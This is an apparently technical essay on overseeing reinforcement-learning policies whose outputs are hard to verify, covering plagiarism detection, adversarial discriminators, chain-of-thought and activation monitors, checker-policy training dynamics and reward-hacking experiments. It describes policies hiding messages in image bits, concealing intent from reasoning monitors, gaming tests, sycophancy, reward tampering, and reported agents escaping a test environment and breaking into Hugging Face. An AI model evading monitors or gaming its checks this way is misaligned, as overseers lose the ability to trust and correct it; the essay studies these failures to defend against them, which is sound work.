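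Disguised copies are harder to catch. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system that plagiarises a novel by rewriting it with a simple scheme. The scheme defeats a text search, although a reader comparing the two books would see the copying at once. Reinforcement learning could favour such schemes without anyone intending it, because once the index catches plain copies, only the copies it misses still score 1.0.

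The remaining problem is to find the right source, and RLAC's division of labour seems well suited to it. A critic could name a likely source, and a side-by-side comparison could serve as the validator. To deter copying, the critic would have to be right more than 10% of the time, a million times the success rate of picking one of the ten million pictures at random. Training might make a critic that accurate, but Wu and colleagues tested RLAC only on factual texts and code. A critic also cannot name a source missing from the collection, such as an unpublished sketch.

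Taylor and colleagues give another example in which neither search nor intelligence helps. System A makes pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A isn't sending hidden messages to system C. The lowest-order bits of a picture, which change its colours too slightly for anyone to see, should be random. A can replace them with a message encrypted with C's public key, which only C can decrypt. To B, the message looks just like random bits, even if B is more intelligent than A.

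An overseer who thought of this trick could overwrite those bits with fresh random ones. But Taylor and colleagues are concerned more generally that an output could differ from what the overseer intended in many ways that don't show, and that the overseer will not think of them all.

### Why imitation makes the problem worse

A discriminator trained on an expert's pictures can miss copies for the same reasons as any other judge. Even if the expert paints only originals, the discriminator can learn to penalise copying only if it can detect differences between copies and originals.

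With *direct supervision*, in which a judge scores the quality of an output, the overseer can try to solve this problem by giving the judge more information. For example, the overseer could show the judge which pictures the policy consulted, or a record of the computation that produced the output.

The overseer cannot do this with a discriminator that learns to tell the expert from the policy, because the record would reveal whose output it is. Write $z$ for the record of the policy's internal state. The ideal score becomes

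$$\log\frac{p(y,z)}{q(y,z)}$$

A human expert never produces a picture together with such a record, so $p(y,z)$ is zero. The ideal discriminator therefore gives every policy output the lowest possible score, whether original or copied, so the policy learns nothing.

If the expert is another language model, developers could show the discriminator both models' reasoning. But the discriminator could then tell the models apart by their habits of reasoning, and the policy would learn to imitate the expert's habits. Many developers also keep their models' reasoning private. RARO's critic receives the expert's answer but not the policy's reasoning.

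Another approach, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers the expert's goal from their behaviour and then scores the policy by that goal. Christiano pointed out that if the inferred goal is a learned scoring function, the overseer returns to direct supervision, where the policy can again know things about its output that the overseer does not.

Imitation can also go wrong because the expert lacks information about the policy. In an example of Christiano's, an expert builds towers from blocks quickly, and 1% of them fall. The policy is clumsier, so its towers always fall if it works quickly, but they would stand if it worked slowly. The expert never works slowly, so an ideal discriminator gives a slowly built tower the lowest possible score. A quick tower that falls scores $\log(0.01/1)$, about −4.6, even if the policy produces nothing else. Training therefore favours the fallen tower over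 the one that stands.

The expert could demonstrate a slower method, but it would need to understand the policy's limitations in detail to choose a suitable one. Christiano suggested using a discriminator to help the expert behave more like the policy, an idea he called "meeting halfway", though he wasn't sure it could work.

Taylor and colleagues treat robust imitation as a separate problem from informed oversight. They ask for a measurable objective on which a better imitation of a human always scores better, with some statistical guarantee that the system will eventually give good answers. Adversarial training is one of their candidates, but they warn that if the discriminator can judge grammar but not content, the policy will learn only to write grammatical answers. Something close to this later happened with Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2, which learned to give short answers without learning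 to give correct ones.

Variational autoencoders learn to generate outputs by compressing and reconstructing examples, and they need no discriminator. But they can imitate a person efficiently only by using reversible algorithms, which Taylor and colleagues consider a fairly strict limitation.

### Asking the policy to explain itself

Under direct supervision, the policy could supply the missing information. Christiano suggested training it to produce a *report* with each output to help the judge. For a picture or a story, the report might list the works that the policy drew on. The judge then needs to make only a few comparisons, and disguising copied material no longer helps because the judge can see the output and its source side by side.

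An honest report can lower the output's score. Suppose an undisclosed copy scores 1.0, an original scores 0.9, and a copy that the policy admits to scores 0, but the overseer adds a bonus $w$ for the admission. The policy then does best by copying, and it will hide the copying if $w$ is less than 1.0 and admit it if $w$ is more than 1.0. No bonus makes original work the best choice, although one above 1.0 would at least let the overseer find out about the copying.

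The judge also has to know whether a report is informative. It can confirm an admission by looking at the named source. But if the report says the policy used no source, checking that claim is as hard as the original problem.

Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* proposes a way around the conflict. The judge first scores the output without reading its explanation, but using everything it has learned from earlier explanations. It then rewards the explanation only for new information. When the policy first uses a trick and explains it, both the output and the explanation score well, but if it uses the trick again, the judge recognises it and both score badly. Training treats each output as a separate episode, so revealing a reusable trick doesn't reduce the policy's reward in the current one.

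For the bonus to work, an explanation has to help the judge with more than one output. If the policy only names the picture it copied, it can earn the bonus again with each of the other sources, up to ten million times. Explaining how it disguised the copy would be much more useful, because the judge could look for the same alterations in other outputs.

Another weakness, Saunders notes, is that each kind of explanation earns its full reward only once, which gives the policy little to learn from. The policy may also be able to use a trick long before it can explain it, and during that time the overseer cannot tell that anything is wrong.

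It is also unclear what a report should contain. Taylor and colleagues point out that a list of sources would reveal plagiarism but not a hidden message, and that adding a description of hidden messages would still miss any problem nobody had thought of. The overseer would need a report format open-ended enough to expose all of these, and a way to train the policy to write such reports.

### Looking inside the policy

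The overseer could instead take the information directly from the policy's computation. This is simple when the policy looks up pictures through a search tool or an external memory, because the software can log which ones the policy opened. If the log lists five pictures, the judge makes five comparisons rather than ten million.

A policy can also copy a picture that it memorised during training, in which case there is no record of it looking anything up. A critic that shares the policy's weights may have an advantage in detecting the copying, because it has memorised the same pictures, but it would still have to recognise the source in an altered copy.

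The judge needs only the facts that the policy uses and that bear on the output's quality. Finding these facts is a narrower task than understanding everything inside the policy, but nobody has a general method for it. The judge could study the same training data, but it might not find the patterns that the policy found.

If the policy's computation showed that an output was designed to exploit one of the judge's biases, the judge could hopefully allow for that. But some exploits would involve no such plan. For example, a certain colour scheme might happen to make the judge overrate pictures. Reinforcement learning would then make that scheme more common even if nothing in the policy's computation represented the judge's error, and a judge inspecting the policy's reasoning could find only ideas about colour. An overseer who kept earlier versions of the policy might still notice when it started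 using the scheme and how its scores changed.

Companies now do some inspection of this kind. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI uses classifiers that read a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, for every token it produces. When a classifier flags something, automated investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

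OpenAI tested the system on recordings of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, as Business Today reported in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In a separate incident that September, it took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the live internet.

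These results suggest that monitoring internals and actions together can catch serious misbehaviour early, although the company ran the replay itself, on an incident it already knew about. They are weaker evidence that this would work for hard-to-verify outputs. Investigators can confirm from logs that a model broke out of a test environment, but nobody has shown that activations can be used to tell whether a picture is original or a research plan is sound.

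### Keeping the reasoning from the grader

The easiest part of a policy's computation to read is its *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write before they answer. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) tested how much access to this reasoning helps a monitor. The older GPT-4o looked for reward hacking in the programming work of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model, during that model's training. GPT-4o did much better with the chain of thought than a monitor that could see only the model's actions and outputs. A monitor weaker than the policy can therefore be effective if it has more information, which supports Christiano's emphasis on information over ability.

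OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines advise developers not to let automated graders see a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Reading the chain of thought might help a checker score an output, but research in 2025 found that when training penalises bad intentions in a model's reasoning, the model can learn to hide them and continue to misbehave.

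This could happen with the copied picture. Suppose the policy writes in its reasoning that it will rework a harbour scene it remembers, and a grader reads this and gives the picture 0. The policy can then raise its score by painting originals, which earns 0.9, or by still reworking the scene but not mentioning it in its reasoning, which earns 1.0. Training favours the second, so the reasoning stops revealing the copying to the grader and to anyone else who relies on it.

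OpenAI separates graders from monitors. Graders set the reward and see only what the policy did. Monitors may read the reasoning and the activations, and they alert people, who can pause the run. This protects the reasoning from direct training pressure, but it gives the grader no new information, so an undetected copy still scores 1.0.

The separation is also easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts several such errors at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. By Anthropic's account, a technical fault exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The fault went unnoticed for a long time and also affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

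A policy might stop writing down what a monitor needs even when its reasoning is not itself rewarded, though the evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not seem to make models much harder to monitor, and that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. Monitors also did better when they could ask the model follow-up questions and read its reasoning about them. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, also from OpenAI, reported that models have trouble controlling what they write in their reasoning, which would make it harder for them to hide something deliberately.

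OpenAI has since put more weight on the risk. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is harder to monitor when it leaves its intention to cheat out of its reasoning, and that the company now measures this during training and before release. By December 2026, OpenAI was reporting that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. It proposed requiring developers to meet criteria for how well they can monitor a model before its capabilities pass a first agreed limit, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Both findings could be right, since reinforcement learning by itself might do little harm to monitoring while greater capability lets a model do more without writing it down.

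An overseer can still use what the monitors find to improve the grader. If a monitor detects from the reasoning that the policy is reworking a harbour scene, the overseer can add that scene to the search index or train the grader to recognise that kind of alteration. The grader would then penalise the copy based on the picture alone. This would still put some pressure on the reasoning, because the copies that continued to score well would tend to be those whose sources the policy had never mentioned.

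## Whether training both together keeps the checker level

The third premise behind trusting an adversarial discriminator is that retraining corrects the checker's errors as fast as the policy finds them.

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano described the contest between the discriminator and the AI system as a repeated *zero-sum game*. When the discriminator correctly tells a human's output from the AI system's, it gains one point and the AI system loses one. A wrong guess does the reverse. Christiano noted that experiments with adversarial training had already shown the need to keep the two players roughly equal. But even equal players can get stuck if each learns only from the other's latest move.

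### Matching pennies

Suppose the policy has two tricks, padding its answers and flattering the user, and the checker can watch for only one at a time. The checker wins a round if it is watching for the trick the policy uses. This is the game of matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin and one wins if the sides match.

Suppose the policy has been padding its outputs. The overseer retrains the checker to watch for padding, so the policy switches to flattery. The overseer then retrains the checker to watch for flattery, and the policy goes back to padding. Because the policy and checker each make the best reply to the other's last move, this cycle never ends. The checker loses every round because the policy trains after the checker's choice is fixed. If both updated at the same time, they would repeat a four-round cycle, and the checker would win two of the rounds.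 RARO's policy cycled through its tricks in much the same way without its replay buffer.

The game does have an equilibrium. If the checker unpredictably watches for each trick half the time, the policy succeeds in half the rounds whichever trick it uses, so it gains nothing by switching. The checker needs a way to learn this strategy.

### Learning from the whole history

Christiano's remedy is to train the checker against all the strategies the policy has used so far, weighted equally, and to reward the checker for being less predictable. He had in mind a method called *multiplicative weights*.

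Suppose the overseer has $N$ checkers. In round $t$, checker $i$ has a loss $\ell_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1, which measures how badly the policy's output fooled it. The overseer uses checker $i$ with probability

$$p_{t,i} = \frac{\exp\big(-\eta \sum_{s<t} \ell_{s,i}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(-\eta \sum_{s<t} \ell_{s,j}\big)}$$

where $\eta$ sets how quickly the probabilities change. The sum counts every earlier round equally, so a trick that the policy dropped long ago still matters. No checker's probability ever reaches zero, although it becomes small for those with heavy losses.

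In a 1,000-round game of matching pennies, the best value of $\eta$ is about 0.074. If the policy pads in the first round, the probability of using the flattery checker falls from 50% to 48.1%. In the endless loop, that probability fell to zero, which is why switching to flattery always worked.

The guarantee concerns *regret*, the difference between the overseer's average loss and the average loss of the single checker that would have done best over the whole game. For multiplicative weights,

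$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}\;-\;\min_i\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,i}\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{8}$$

The first term on the right is the price of starting without knowing which checker is best. The second is the price of changing the probabilities in steps rather than smoothly. Choosing $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and the bound on average regret becomes

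$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

With eight checkers and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.032. (A looser version of the bound in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) gives 0.091 for the same numbers.) Making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

For the two checkers in matching pennies, the bound is 0.019. One of the checkers would have caught the policy in at least half the rounds, whichever trick it used more. The policy therefore succeeds in at most 51.9% of rounds on average, compared with every round in the loop. This holds even if the policy knows the probabilities. The overseer can also use the weighted average of all the checkers' scores as the reward, which leaves no random choice to conceal.

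Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proved in 1999 that a player using the multiplicative weights method does about as well on average as equilibrium play would guarantee, whatever the opponent does. *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* (2016) points out that this result doesn't mean play settles at the equilibrium, and that the equilibrium can even "repel" the method.

### What neural networks break

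Regret compares the overseer only with the checkers on its list. If all eight accept the same fallacy, the policy can use it in every round while the overseer's regret is zero, since no checker on the list would have done better. In the ideal game, the list would include every possible checker. If the checker is a network with a billion 16-bit weights, each setting of the weights counts as a separate checker, so $N$ is $2^{16\text{ billion}}$. The formula would then require about 5 trillion rounds to bring average regret down to 0.032, and the overseer would have to keep track of every setting.

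Developers instead adjust one network by gradient descent, which may not find the best checker for the available data. Multiplicative weights also requires the loss of every checker after every round, including the ones the overseer didn't use. Computing those losses requires correct judgments of the policy's output, which are scarce on hard-to-verify tasks.

Average play also differs from current play. When both players have low regret, their strategies averaged over the whole game approach an equilibrium. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) explains that the remaining gap equals the sum of their total regrets divided by the number of rounds. For gradient descent in matching pennies, *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) shows that total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average strategy converges.

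The strategies in any single round can differ greatly from the average over training. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports that play in games like matching pennies concentrates on choosing one side outright, whereas the equilibrium is an even mixture. A developer who releases only the final policy could therefore release one that relies heavily on some trick, even if the average looks balanced. To benefit from the guarantee, the developer would have to keep old versions and pick among them at random.

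Christiano thinks that very capable players might not need many rounds, because they could see where the game was leading and play sensibly from the start. The scheme would then need much less human judgment. But today's methods train over many rounds, and for them the mathematics is at best a reason to expect that learning from the whole history works better than reacting only to the latest outputs.

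### Where each side has the advantage

Unlike the players in matching pennies, the policy and the checker have different tasks. The policy needs to find only one weakness in the checker, while the checker has to be right about every kind of output the policy might produce.

The policy also receives a score for every attempt. R1-Zero's training run produced about 5.3 million scored answers. If one answer in a million exploited a flaw in a checker, a run of that length would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one. If the rest of its group scored 0, GRPO would strongly reinforce that answer.

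The overseer's main advantage is that it can act after seeing what the policy did. It can study the outputs and pause the policy while it updates the checker. It can replay old outputs so that the checker doesn't forget them. It can also restart the policy from a version saved before the trick appeared. The restarted policy loses what it learned in the abandoned run, but the checker keeps all the examples.

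These advantages matter most if the checker updates often. Suppose each training step doubles the odds of a trick that starts in one output in 1,000. After ten steps, about half of all outputs contain it. A checker that trains on 256 new outputs at every step will probably have seen an example within three steps. If the checker is retrained only every 100 steps, the policy will use the trick in most of its outputs for about 90 of those steps.

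Restarting from an earlier version of the policy fixes only harm that stays inside training. It doesn't undo what an agent has done to outside systems, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Persistent negatives

Ma and colleagues, at Meta, tested a modest form of replay in September 2026. They changed only the discriminator's negatives in GAD. In each batch of 256 comparisons, half the negatives came from the policy's current answers and half from a pool of earlier ones, each stored with its prompt and the expert's answer. GRPO still trained the policy only on new answers, so the earlier answers affected the policy only through the discriminator's scores.

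They explain the purpose of the pool of old comparisons with a prompt that has three kinds of answer: a correct one, a fabricated one and an unhelpful refusal. If an update makes the policy switch from fabricating to refusing, a discriminator trained only on new answers sees almost no more fabrications, even though the policy could easily return to them. With the pool, old comparisons make up half of the discriminator's loss, so it must keep scoring fabrications correctly to reach a low loss.

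The pool also makes the reward less sensitive to sudden changes in the policy. In the earlier example, where the expert gives answer A 80% of the time and the policy 20%, the score gap was 2.77. Now suppose that the pool contains A and B equally often. The negatives are then 35% A and 65% B, and the gap becomes

$$\log\frac{0.8/0.35}{0.2/0.65} \approx 2.01$$

A still scores higher, but by less.

This steadiness comes with a bias in the reward. Suppose the policy reaches the expert's 80% while the pool is still evenly divided. The negatives are then 65% A, so A scores about 0.77 above B, although the correct gap is zero. The reward therefore pushes the policy past the expert's proportions until the pool catches up. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate if it removes more random error than it adds through this kind of bias. They assume this condition in the proof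 and do not measure whether it held in training.

Ma and colleagues trained two policies, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on GPT-5-Chat's answers. Three language models judged the policies' answers to four sets of prompts. Averaged over the four sets, persistent negatives beat ordinary GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the policy and the judge. Both methods gave the discriminator the same number of examples and training steps. All 24 comparisons favoured persistent negatives, but they caution that the comparisons are not independent, since they share prompts and reference answers.

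They also measured how often the discriminator could tell the policy's newest answers from the expert's before training on them. Accuracy below 50% means that the policy was briefly ahead of the discriminator. Accuracy fell below 50% at six of 748 steps with GAD and at one with persistent negatives. The lowest accuracy was 41.4% with GAD and 46.1% with persistent negatives. These figures come from a single run, so the difference between six dips and one could be partly due to luck.

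The discriminator's average accuracy was about 90% under both methods, so it was comfortably ahead nearly all the time and the experiment was not a hard test of it. The pool held only 4,096 comparisons, enough to cover the last 16 steps, so it could not have contained examples of a trick from 100 steps earlier. The gains more likely came from steadier rewards than from long memory. RARO's buffer, which keeps pairs from the whole run, is closer to what Christiano recommended.

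### Training an attacker first

An overseer can also look for the checker's weaknesses before the policy exploits them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the Hacker, to exploit a fixed reward model and another, the Auditor, to detect the exploits.

The Hacker is a language model whose reward is the reward model's score plus a bonus for escaping detection. The Auditor is a small classifier of 25 to 50 million parameters that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. Its positive examples are answers that people preferred, which the team also checked against task-specific measures of quality. Its negative examples are Hacker answers that outscore the preferred answer and shift the activations in a different direction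 from the one that separates preferred from rejected answers.

Here too, the Auditor trains partly on a buffer of 1,000 old Hacker answers that it had failed to detect. Beigi and colleagues compare this to *fictitious play*, a method from game theory in which each player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour.

They then freeze the Auditor and train the final policy on a reward that multiplies the reward model's score $R$ by the Auditor's estimate $A$ raised to a power:

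$$R(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an answer that the Auditor scores as 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, and one scored at 20% keeps 4%.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on *sycophancy* (abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees), on excessive length, and on code that games its tests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Reward model retrained on Hacker answers | With the Auditor |
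|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of code tests (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Programs correct on held-out tests (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

The Auditor removed most of the hacking with almost no loss of usefulness, though gaming was still nearly five times as common as before training. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers helped less. Beigi and colleagues argue that this is because retraining is a one-time fix, whereas the Auditor judges answers throughout training. But the Auditor was also frozen by then, so its advantage may instead come from its access to the activations. In a test on high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21, compared with 0.78 and 0.34 from GPT-4, which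 read only the text.

The experiments also give some direct evidence about pace. By default, the Hacker received five updates for each Auditor update during a warm-up, and after that the Auditor trained only when the Hacker was fooling it. The final gaming rate was 18.4% with this default, 24.1% with three Hacker updates per Auditor update, and 22.2% with ten. If the Auditor trains too often, the Hacker has little to learn from and discovers fewer exploits, but if it trains too rarely, it misses the exploits the Hacker finds. Cutting the buffer from 1,000 answers to 250 raised the gaming rate to 25.0%. These results support Christiano's point about rough equality and the value of remembering old tricks.

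### Exploits that are new to the checker

The Auditors in the table were tested on the same kinds of exploit they had trained on. Beigi and colleagues also tested Auditors on other kinds, measuring the probability that an Auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit. Guessing would score 0.5. Auditors scored 0.79 to 0.84 on the kind they had trained on, and 0.75 to 0.77 when they trained on sycophancy and were tested on excessive length, or the reverse. When either the training or the test exploit was gaming code tests, they scored only 0.55 to 0.62.

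The final policies showed a similar pattern. Their rate of gaming fell from 61.3% to 48.2% with an Auditor trained only on sycophancy, and was 19.6% with an Auditor trained on gaming.

Hacking itself spread more easily. After a Hacker trained only on gaming code tests, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. This is worrying for the third premise, because a policy may apply what it learns from one exploit in areas where the checker has not been trained.

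Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, made a similar comparison with altered text. They studied models that score text for search engines and reward models for reinforcement learning. To test a reward model, they took a pair of answers, one that people had chosen and one they had rejected. A search program edited the rejected answer step by step, and it succeeded if the edited answer scored higher than the chosen one. To make the reward model more robust, they altered texts during training and penalised the model whenever an altered text outscored the original.

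The most robust reward model trained on several kinds of alteration together. The table gives the attacks' success rates before and after this training.

| Kind of alteration | Used in training | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random edits | yes | 93.3 | 62.7 |
| Word changes guided by the reward model's own gradients | yes | 95.3 | 64.7 |
| Word changes suggested by another language model | no | 99.3 | 97.0 |
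| Unrelated sentences added to a good answer | yes | 2.33 | 0.03 |

(In the last row, an attack succeeds if the addition raises the score at all.)

The attacks' success rate fell by about 30 percentage points for the two kinds of edit that the reward model had trained on, but by only 2.3 for the kind it hadn't. The training did slow the unfamiliar attack, which needed about 83 edits on average instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues warn against treating the high success rates as a failure of the method, because they allowed the search up to 512 steps with 256 candidates at each. They found that smaller searches make a model look more robust than it is. The large search is probably the more relevant test for reinforcement learning, since a policy may generate millions of outputs.

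They also trained policies against these reward models, which stayed fixed throughout. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, compared the resulting answers. With the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy trained on the robust reward model won 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained on the ordinary reward model won 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant but small. The policies trained on the robust reward models also stayed closer to their starting point, which is consistent with less hacking, although the team did not count hacked answers.

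In both projects, the checker had stopped learning before the final policy began training. The results therefore show that training against attacks makes a fixed checker harder to exploit, but that this protection weakens, sometimes almost to nothing, against unfamiliar kinds of exploit. A checker that kept training might learn to detect a new exploit, but it would probably miss it at first. The third premise then depends on how much damage the policy can do before the checker learns to detect the exploit.

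### Whether a brief lead is fatal

Paul Bricman, an AI safety researcher, assumed that even a small lead for the policy over the checker would be catastrophic. He expected a capable agent to use that lead to gain a lasting advantage without the checker detecting it. He also assumed that a sufficiently capable agent can exploit any fixed checker, and that people cannot improve their judgment fast enough to do the checking themselves.

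His proposal, an *oversight league*, borrows from AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II against many versions of itself. The agent and the checker each train against the other's latest version and a mixture of its past versions. The checker also trains against simulated future versions of the agent, so it can avoid updates the agent would easily get around.

Bricman adds some training for the checker alone, to keep it ahead. One method would search for the inputs the checker scores highest, which are likely to be absurd, and train it on them as negative examples. The lead must stay small, because an agent that fails every time learns nothing. Bricman takes the success of adversarial image generators as evidence that this balance is possible, though he acknowledges they are notoriously difficult to train.

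If even a brief lead by the policy over the discriminator is fatal, the evidence from current methods is discouraging. The discriminator fell below chance once in 748 steps, even with persistent negatives. This did no lasting harm, because the policy was only writing chat answers and the discriminator recovered. A brief lead would also do no lasting harm with most hard-to-verify outputs during training. If a policy learns to write persuasive but invalid proofs for twenty steps, this wastes some computing time, but training can go back to an earlier version.

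Bricman's assumption is more plausible for agents that act outside the training environment, or for a policy that could influence its own future training. An overseer can make the assumption less likely to hold by keeping the policy isolated until the checker has caught up. No experiments have tested the proposal, and simulating future versions of a large policy would take a lot of compute.

### Turner's objection

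Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone will find a grader that a capable agent cannot exploit. In a 2022 essay with Garrett Baker, he considered systems in which one part proposes plans, another grades them, and the proposer is motivated to get high grades. The proposer then has a reason to search for plans that fool the grader, even when the goal is as simple as planting flowers.

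Part of his argument rests on the *optimiser's curse*. The option with the highest estimated value tends to be one we have overestimated, and the effect grows with the number of options. Suppose all plans are equally good and the grader's errors are normally distributed. The top-rated of 100 plans will be overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and the top-rated of a million by about 4.9. A stronger proposer can search more widely, so it finds larger errors.

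Turner rejects the reply that the grader could improve along with the proposer. That reply usually assumes that evaluating a plan is easier than producing one, but he denies that this holds when the proposer knows how the grader works and designs plans to mislead it. He suspects that a human-level grader could not withstand a human-level proposer, and he sees no reason why the grader would fare better as both became more capable.

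The experiments with unfamiliar exploits give this argument some support. But Turner was criticising agents whose own goal is a high grade, and he explicitly exempted the use of a grader during training to give an agent some other goal, such as caring about the flowers. A policy trained against a discriminator may end up aiming at good answers, at high scores, or at nothing we would call a goal, and his objection applies fully only if it aims at high scores.

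Some evidence suggests that training can push policies in that direction. Wang and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks, each easier to exploit in serious ways than the last. Models that had learned the simpler tricks were more likely to exploit their evaluator later, and a few tampered with the reward without having been trained to do so. An imperfect checker that rewards small exploits early may therefore train the policy to target the checker. If so, correcting the checker's small errors quickly would matter more than their immediate effect on quality suggests.

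### Settling on a better-hidden trick

Training the policy and checker together can also appear to succeed while the hacking continues. The shared blind spots that Wang and colleagues warn of could become what they call "a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking". Each correction removes the exploits that the checker can recognise, and the policy shifts probability to outputs that still score well, which could be honest work or tricks that the checker cannot see.

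Suppose a policy uses ten tricks, each in a different 2% of its outputs, and the checker learns to detect nine of them. Training then reduces detected hacking from 18% of outputs to zero. If the policy switches to the tenth trick in all of those outputs, the true rate is still 20%. An overseer who looks only at the checker's reports would conclude that training had solved the problem.

The discriminator stops improving if the policy's remaining trick leaves no difference it can learn to detect, even though the two models have completely opposed objectives. More rounds of the same training will not help then. Updating the checker also doesn't guarantee that it will keep up with the policy. Wang and colleagues cite research in which repeatedly refreshing a reward model reduced over-optimisation, but only with certain choices about how to update it and which data to carry over.

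They recommend adding either competition, in which the checker trains specifically on the policy's exploits, or an outside source of human preferences. To test the checker, they suggest continually training separate models to find uncatalogued exploits rather than relying on a fixed set of known hacks, since developers could tune the checker to that set and remain unaware of new ones. An overseer could keep some of the newly found exploits out of the checker's training and measure how many the checker catches. This would be a better test than the checker's accuracy on the policy's own outputs, but someone would still have to recognise the new exploits as exploits.

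## Where the checker's correct labels come from

The last premise behind trusting an adversarial discriminator is that its training labels are correct. If the checker accepts an invalid proof from the policy and the overseer retrains the checker on that verdict, the checker becomes more likely to accept similar proofs. A discriminator trained to tell an expert's proofs from the policy's has reliable labels, but they record who wrote each proof, not whether it is valid. Labels that correct the checker's mistakes have to come from a source other than the policy and the checker.

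### Why a fooled checker cannot correct itself

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a version of this for reinforcement learning against a fixed verifier. They imagine an overseer who has a complete record of training, including every prompt, answer, score and change to the policy's weights, but no other information about which answers are correct.

Two training runs can produce identical records even if every answer the verifier accepts is correct in one run and some accepted answers are wrong in the other. If both runs start from the same policy and use the same random choices, they produce the same first answer. The verifier gives it the same score in both runs, the policy changes in the same way, and this repeats at every later step. An alarm that relies only on the record therefore goes off as often when there are no errors as when there are many.

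Knowing that the verifier makes errors wouldn't show which proofs are invalid. Suppose it accepts two kinds of proof and one of them is invalid. An update that makes the first kind rarer helps if that kind is invalid and hurts if the second is. The verifier's record is the same in both cases, so no rule for adjusting the training based on that record can guarantee fewer errors without risking making correct proofs rarer.

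The proof assumes a fixed verifier, but the same reasoning applies to a checker that keeps learning, as long as nothing in its training depends on which answers are correct.

Moya and colleagues add that knowledge of the task can rule out some of the possibilities. A checker built from a language model has a lot of this knowledge. RARO's critic, for example, could compute an integral itself. A checker may therefore catch some of its own mistakes by reasoning for longer, but it can't find those that its knowledge doesn't expose.

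### When wrong rewards take over

A verifier that accepts a few wrong answers can still train a policy well, depending partly on how common those answers are at the start of training. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the policy gives a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability that it gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The average reward is $p = p_G + p_H$, so it doesn't depend on what share of the accepted answers is correct.

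In the simplest case, Moya and colleagues consider one prompt with three possible answers: a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected one. The policy has a separate adjustable number for each. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)(p_H-p_G)$$

Whichever accepted answer is more common gains on the other, because the policy produces it more often and so collects more reward for it. Suppose the policy starts with 20% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 50% rejected answers. Solving the equations gives this course of training:

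| Accepted (%) | Correct (%) | Accepted errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 79 | 28 | 51 |
| 91 | 27 | 64 |
| 96 | 24 | 72 |
| 99 | 15 | 84 |

Correct answers become more common at first, because they and the accepted errors both replace rejected answers. Once few rejected answers remain, the accepted errors can become more common only by replacing correct answers. The reward rises throughout. If the policy had started with 30% correct answers and 20% accepted errors, the correct answers would have replaced the errors instead.

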